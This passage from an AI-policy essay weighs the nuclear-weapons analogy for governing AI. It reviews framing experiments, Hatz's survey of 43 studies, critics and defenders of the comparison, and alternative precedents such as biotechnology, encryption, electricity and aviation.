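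The nuclear comparison can make one audience complacent and another panic, depending on which part of the history they have in mind. People who propose an atomic energy agency for AI can become complacent if they assume that the original one succeeded. The researchers and executives who mentioned nuclear war in their 2023 statement on extinction, by contrast, wanted to alarm people. CISAC worries about that alarm, and warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

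### Experiments on comparisons and opinion

Psychologists have tested whether a comparison can change what people recommend. In 1981 Thomas Gilovich gave Stanford political science students one of two versions of an invented crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democracy. One version had trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. The other had reminders of Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after President Johnson's secretary of state. Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention. But they rated the crisis no more similar to the Second World War than the other students did, so they seem not to have noticed the influence.

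Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found a similar effect with metaphors in 2011. They asked people how to reduce crime in an imaginary city. Nearly three quarters of those who had read that crime was a "beast" preferred tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who had read that it was a "virus". A Dutch team failed to reproduce the result in 2014, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported finding it again in 2015. The effect may be real, but it probably depends on the wording and the topic.

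Direct evidence about AI policy is scarcer. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes a large study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, and cites decades of research showing that metaphors can change people's behaviour without their realising it. But a study of the metaphors people already use can't show whether hearing a new one would change their views on a law. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by describing the same AI bill to two random groups, mentioning nuclear weapons to one and aviation to the other, and comparing their support. Until someone does this on a large scale, claims that the nuclear comparison is distorting public opinion are plausible guesses.

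### Hatz's review of 43 studies

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions. Hatz then followed the works' reference lists, and left out those that didn't engage closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations. The 43 that remained fell into four problem areas.

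| Problem area | What researchers take from nuclear history |
|---|---|
| Early development | Secrecy, scientists' warnings and the plans of 1946 |
| International security | Deterrence, races and control of scarce inputs |
| International institutions and agreements | The atomic energy agency and arms control treaties |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power stations |

The fourth area is the newest and most optimistic. It draws mainly on how governments keep nuclear power stations safe, so the objection that AI isn't a bomb doesn't weaken its ideas. One of these is affirmative safety, which requires a company to show that certain risks fall below a limit set in advance, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. Other researchers study nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident even if a supplier was at fault,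 caps the amount it owes and requires insurance. Another proposal is for AI developers to decide in advance which events they will report as incidents.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies don't closely resemble each other. Researchers use it in three such ways. They borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to AI. They look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. And they cite the bold proposals of 1946 to argue that governments should at least discuss equally bold ones for AI.

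A model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), which Hatz summarises, is a good example of the first use. It combines the fears of an arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. In the model, spending on safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. The researchers took part of the structure from nuclear strategy and changed what didn't fit.

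The way Hatz chose the 43 studies limits what the review can show. Someone who concluded that nuclear history had nothing to offer would have had little reason to study a nuclear case closely and make recommendations from it, so such skeptics are likely to be missing. The introduction cites several critics, but the review mostly covers people who found the comparison worthwhile. It shows that the comparison has several uses, but it can't show how often people who use it go wrong. Nor does it support the conclusion that this research is "indispensable".

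### Whether the comparison could ever be unhelpful

Hatz also argues that differences can be lessons, since it is valuable to find out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it makes the comparison hard to criticise, because a researcher who studies the atomic energy agency learns something whether they conclude that an AI version would work or fail. By that standard, comparing AI with an unrelated technology such as lighthouses would be useful too, since it would also turn up plenty of differences.

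A stricter standard is whether the comparison leads people to true beliefs that they would not have reached as easily by studying AI directly or studying another technology. Much of the criticism of an atomic energy agency for AI does not meet this standard. For example, anyone who knows that software is easy to copy can see that it will be hard to inspect, without comparing it to nuclear material.

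Other lessons pass the test. Iraq's secret programme showed the danger of limiting inspectors to declared sites, and negotiators of an AI treaty could easily repeat that mistake, because governments prefer to control where inspectors go. The lesson from Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, also in the review, passes too. American officials shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. Jason Matheny, a former White House official whom Klyman and Piliero quote, has called for an equivalent for AI that a country would want its rivals to have. Ding found that simple safety technology is much easier to share than complex technology, because sharing complex technology requires close technical cooperation, which can expose secrets. A government would need to know this before sharing its methods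 for securing AI models with a rival.

The comparison can also do harm in each of the three ways that Hatz considers useful. A borrowed concept can carry assumptions. For example, people may expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to be as stable as nuclear deterrence, although it requires countries to attack first. A warning can be too broad, as when someone concludes from the Baruch Plan that rival powers will never agree. Famous proposals can narrow the search for new ones. At least ten works in Hatz's review discuss the atomic energy agency as a model, and its fame is probably one reason.

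The comparison can fail, but people have to judge each use of it separately. Hatz's other argument for continuing the research is stronger than the argument from differences. Policymakers already compare AI with the bomb, so someone needs to know enough nuclear history to correct them. That would be worth doing even if the comparison were bad.

### The general-purpose technology objection

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the best-developed case against the nuclear model in AI Frontiers in June 2025. They call AI a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that has uses across the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Nuclear fission, by contrast, has two major uses, and weapons have mattered far more to international politics than power stations, which supply less than a tenth of the world's energy.

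Horowitz and Kahn describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear materials for energy but refuse them to countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if the resource it controls is excludable, meaning that its owners can keep others from using it. Enriched uranium and plutonium are excludable, but Horowitz and Kahn think AI chips are much less so, because people smuggle them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If cheaper open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, restricting the best chips will not prevent many important uses of AI.

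They would rather govern AI where people use it. Governments already have rules for bank loans, consumer products and weapons tests, and can update them. As examples to follow, they suggest the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the law of the sea, which all manage technologies or activities that are open to many countries.

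This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans unfairly, that is a problem for banking regulators, and inspecting data centres wouldn't help. The argument is less persuasive for a model that could help a stranger design a virus. No existing regulator is responsible for that user, who isn't a bank or a hospital and won't apply for a licence.

In reply to this worry, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to build. They point out that more physics PhDs would also help, and that governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. But a university takes years to train one physicist, who can work for one employer at a time and may refuse to build a weapon. Thousands of people could use a model with the same knowledge at once. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote in 2025 that it was uncertain whether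 AI posed such risks at all. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 make the cyber risks, at least, harder to dismiss.

The FDA, one of the regulatory models Horowitz and Kahn prefer, is also stricter than it looks. It forbids a company to sell a new drug until the company has shown that the drug is safe and effective. A similar rule for frontier AI would burden developers far more than the voluntary American framework of 2026. Horowitz and Kahn have good reasons to reject nonproliferation as the general plan for AI, but these don't rule out strict control of a few dangerous AI models. They accept that superintelligence might give its developer a lasting advantage, in which case AI would become more like nuclear weapons.

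### Critics of particular parts of the comparison

Other critics accept some of the comparison and reject the rest. Gibbons likens AI executives to a president ordering a nuclear launch, and thinks the comparison captures the danger of letting one person make an enormous decision. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it for the first use of nuclear weapons. In some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person has to agree. An AI company could similarly require a second person, whom the chief executive can't dismiss, to approve the release of a powerful model. This use of the comparison is unusually practical and doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a weapon.

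Gibbons criticises attempts to imitate the Manhattan Project and also quotes a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy", which argues that nuclear history contains nothing like the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". This is the most serious objection to using the comparison to study control after release, because the American government never had to control nuclear weapons that a hundred million people already had.

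The nearest nuclear precedent is probably Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. The United States and its allies gave other countries research reactors, fuel and training on the condition that they use them peacefully. India took the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. The suppliers had lost control of how India used the reactor, much as a developer loses control of a published model. But they could still refuse to send more fuel and equipment, and India could not copy the reactor and distribute the copies. The precedent therefore supports the essay's objection more than it weakens it.

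In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss nuclear weapons and AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, calls the comparison "informative and incomplete". Several participants objected to talk of a Manhattan Project. Participants also doubted that governments could create a full equivalent of the nonproliferation system for AI, and favoured starting with small agreements and voluntary commitments.

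The report also warns against treating "AI" as a single thing. A model that schedules maintenance at a missile base poses very different risks from one that advises a president on whether to launch. The participants advised specifying the system, what it does and what role people keep before judging the risk. The same advice would improve many nuclear comparisons, in which it is often unclear whether "AI" means a company's hosted model, a published model or a hypothetical superintelligence.

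In an October podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that countries should govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks. They said domestic governance was also the harder and more urgent work with nuclear weapons. They found part of the comparison useful, even though the episode was about its limits.

### The case for using the bomb

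Defenders of the comparison often begin with the size of the danger. Allison (2024), who wrote about AI arms control with Henry Kissinger, advises governments to "consult history" and calls nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case. He means that they let governments kill millions of people and perhaps end human life, and that scientists and strategists tried to manage them. Genetic engineering is arguably more recent and could also be used to kill millions, so the choice is less obvious than Allison suggests. But genetic engineering has not dominated relations between great powers as nuclear weapons have.

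Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that people should compare AI with nuclear weapons instead of defaulting to the Industrial Revolution or electrification. He says AI and nuclear weapons share similar systemic risks, a need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. The first two points are the strongest. Speculation and inadequate institutions were also typical of the early railways, so they don't support the nuclear comparison in particular. Still, anyone who compares AI only with electricity will tend to assume that its harms will be local and that society will have time to adjust, and Chakravorti is right that these assumptions need defending.

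*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, defends borrowing concepts from arms control. One of these is the nuclear taboo, the strong moral disapproval that has helped discourage governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. A taboo needs a clear line, and using a nuclear weapon is unmistakable. People use AI billions of times a day, so a taboo could cover only particular uses. One candidate is letting AI control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control that decision.

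Ord makes the most modest claim, which is therefore the hardest to refute. He uses the bomb as a source of hints about dangers and strategies, and warns readers not to treat it as a detailed guide. He notes that when he wrote in 2022, unlike when the bomb was developed, the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies and universities were likely to take part. Even without these differences, he adds, such a complicated process might not turn out the same way twice.

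One of the differences Ord listed has since shrunk. He hoped that AI would avoid arms-race dynamics, but by 2025 American officials were openly describing it as a race. Lists of differences can therefore become outdated. Hatz finds that the research has also shifted its focus, from the scientists of the 1940s towards later treaties and inspections, and suggests that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can publish.

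Ord's method may be more useful than any single hint. He diagrams the requirements for a bomb, showing which are necessary and which are alternatives. A country needed the basic concepts, political commitment, and a way to make either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb. Both types required natural uranium, but enrichment was necessary only for the first and a reactor only for the second, so blocking either one left the other route open.

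An organisation that wants a frontier model must either train one or get the weights of an existing one. Training requires many chips, data and good methods. Weights become available if someone steals them or the developer publishes them. A limit on large numbers of chips therefore blocks training but doesn't stop an organisation from getting existing weights. This conclusion depends only on how a model can be obtained, so it would hold whether or not AI resembles the bomb.

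### Other technologies as precedents

People have compared AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies, including fire, the human brain, climate change and contact with aliens. Some describe what AI is or how it works, while others describe its uses or effects. Only some involve a technology that people have tried to control. The table compares nuclear weapons with four such technologies.

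| Precedent | Scarce input | Can users copy it? | Control after release | What people may overlook about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | No | Governments guard and count the material | Copying and everyday civilian use |
| Biotechnology | Skill and some materials | Often, because organisms multiply | Laboratory rules and screening of DNA orders | AI users need no laboratory |
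| Encryption | None | Yes | Almost none over who has it | AI is less defensive and needs far more hardware |
| Electricity | Power plants and grids | No | Safety codes, and suppliers can cut users off | Theft and deliberate large-scale attacks |
| Aviation | Aircraft and spare parts | No | Regulators can ground a type of aircraft | Rivals that want to evade the rules |

The best example of scientists agreeing to stop comes from biotechnology. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976. Szilard's plan of 1939 had failed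 because the Paris team wouldn't join, but Berg's group faced no world war and little commercial pressure, whereas AI companies in 2026 face a great deal of commercial pressure.

Later events in biology are less encouraging. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. In 2017 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The project cost about $100,000. Once the genetic sequence was public, the remaining obstacles were skill, money and the willingness of companies to refuse suspicious orders. Klyman and Piliero consider the convention a feasible model for AI, but its record is a reason to want inspections as well.

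Encryption is the closest match for published weights. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. In the meantime, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. The government relaxed most of its restrictions in January 2000. This history strongly supports the view that no government can recall software once it is public. But losing control of encryption did limited harm because encryption mainly protects people, and the same may not be true of AI.

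Electricity, the precedent Martin and Halina preferred, also allows some control after release. Suppliers can disconnect a customer, much as an AI company can close an account.

Aviation offers an example of a recall. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the American regulator kept it out of service for 20 months. They could do this because airlines need official approval to fly, as well as airports, trained pilots and spare parts. A government could withdraw a hosted AI model in the same way, as the American government showed with Fable 5. But aviation accidents are frequent enough to learn from and small enough for society to survive, so aviation is a poor guide to any AI disaster so large that society could not withstand a second one.

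Other useful precedents set rules for using a technology without limiting who has it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but agreed to follow rules when operating near each other and to warn of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could similarly notify each other of AI accidents and the start of large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

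There are so many precedents that anyone can find one to support the policy they already want. Opponents of regulation can cite encryption, and supporters can cite aviation. It is fairer to decide first which features matter, such as whether users can copy the technology, and then look at every case that has them. For published model weights, that means studying encryption and genetic sequences before uranium. For an agreement between the United States and China, there are few cases other than arms control in which rival great powers accepted limits on something they both considered vital to their security.
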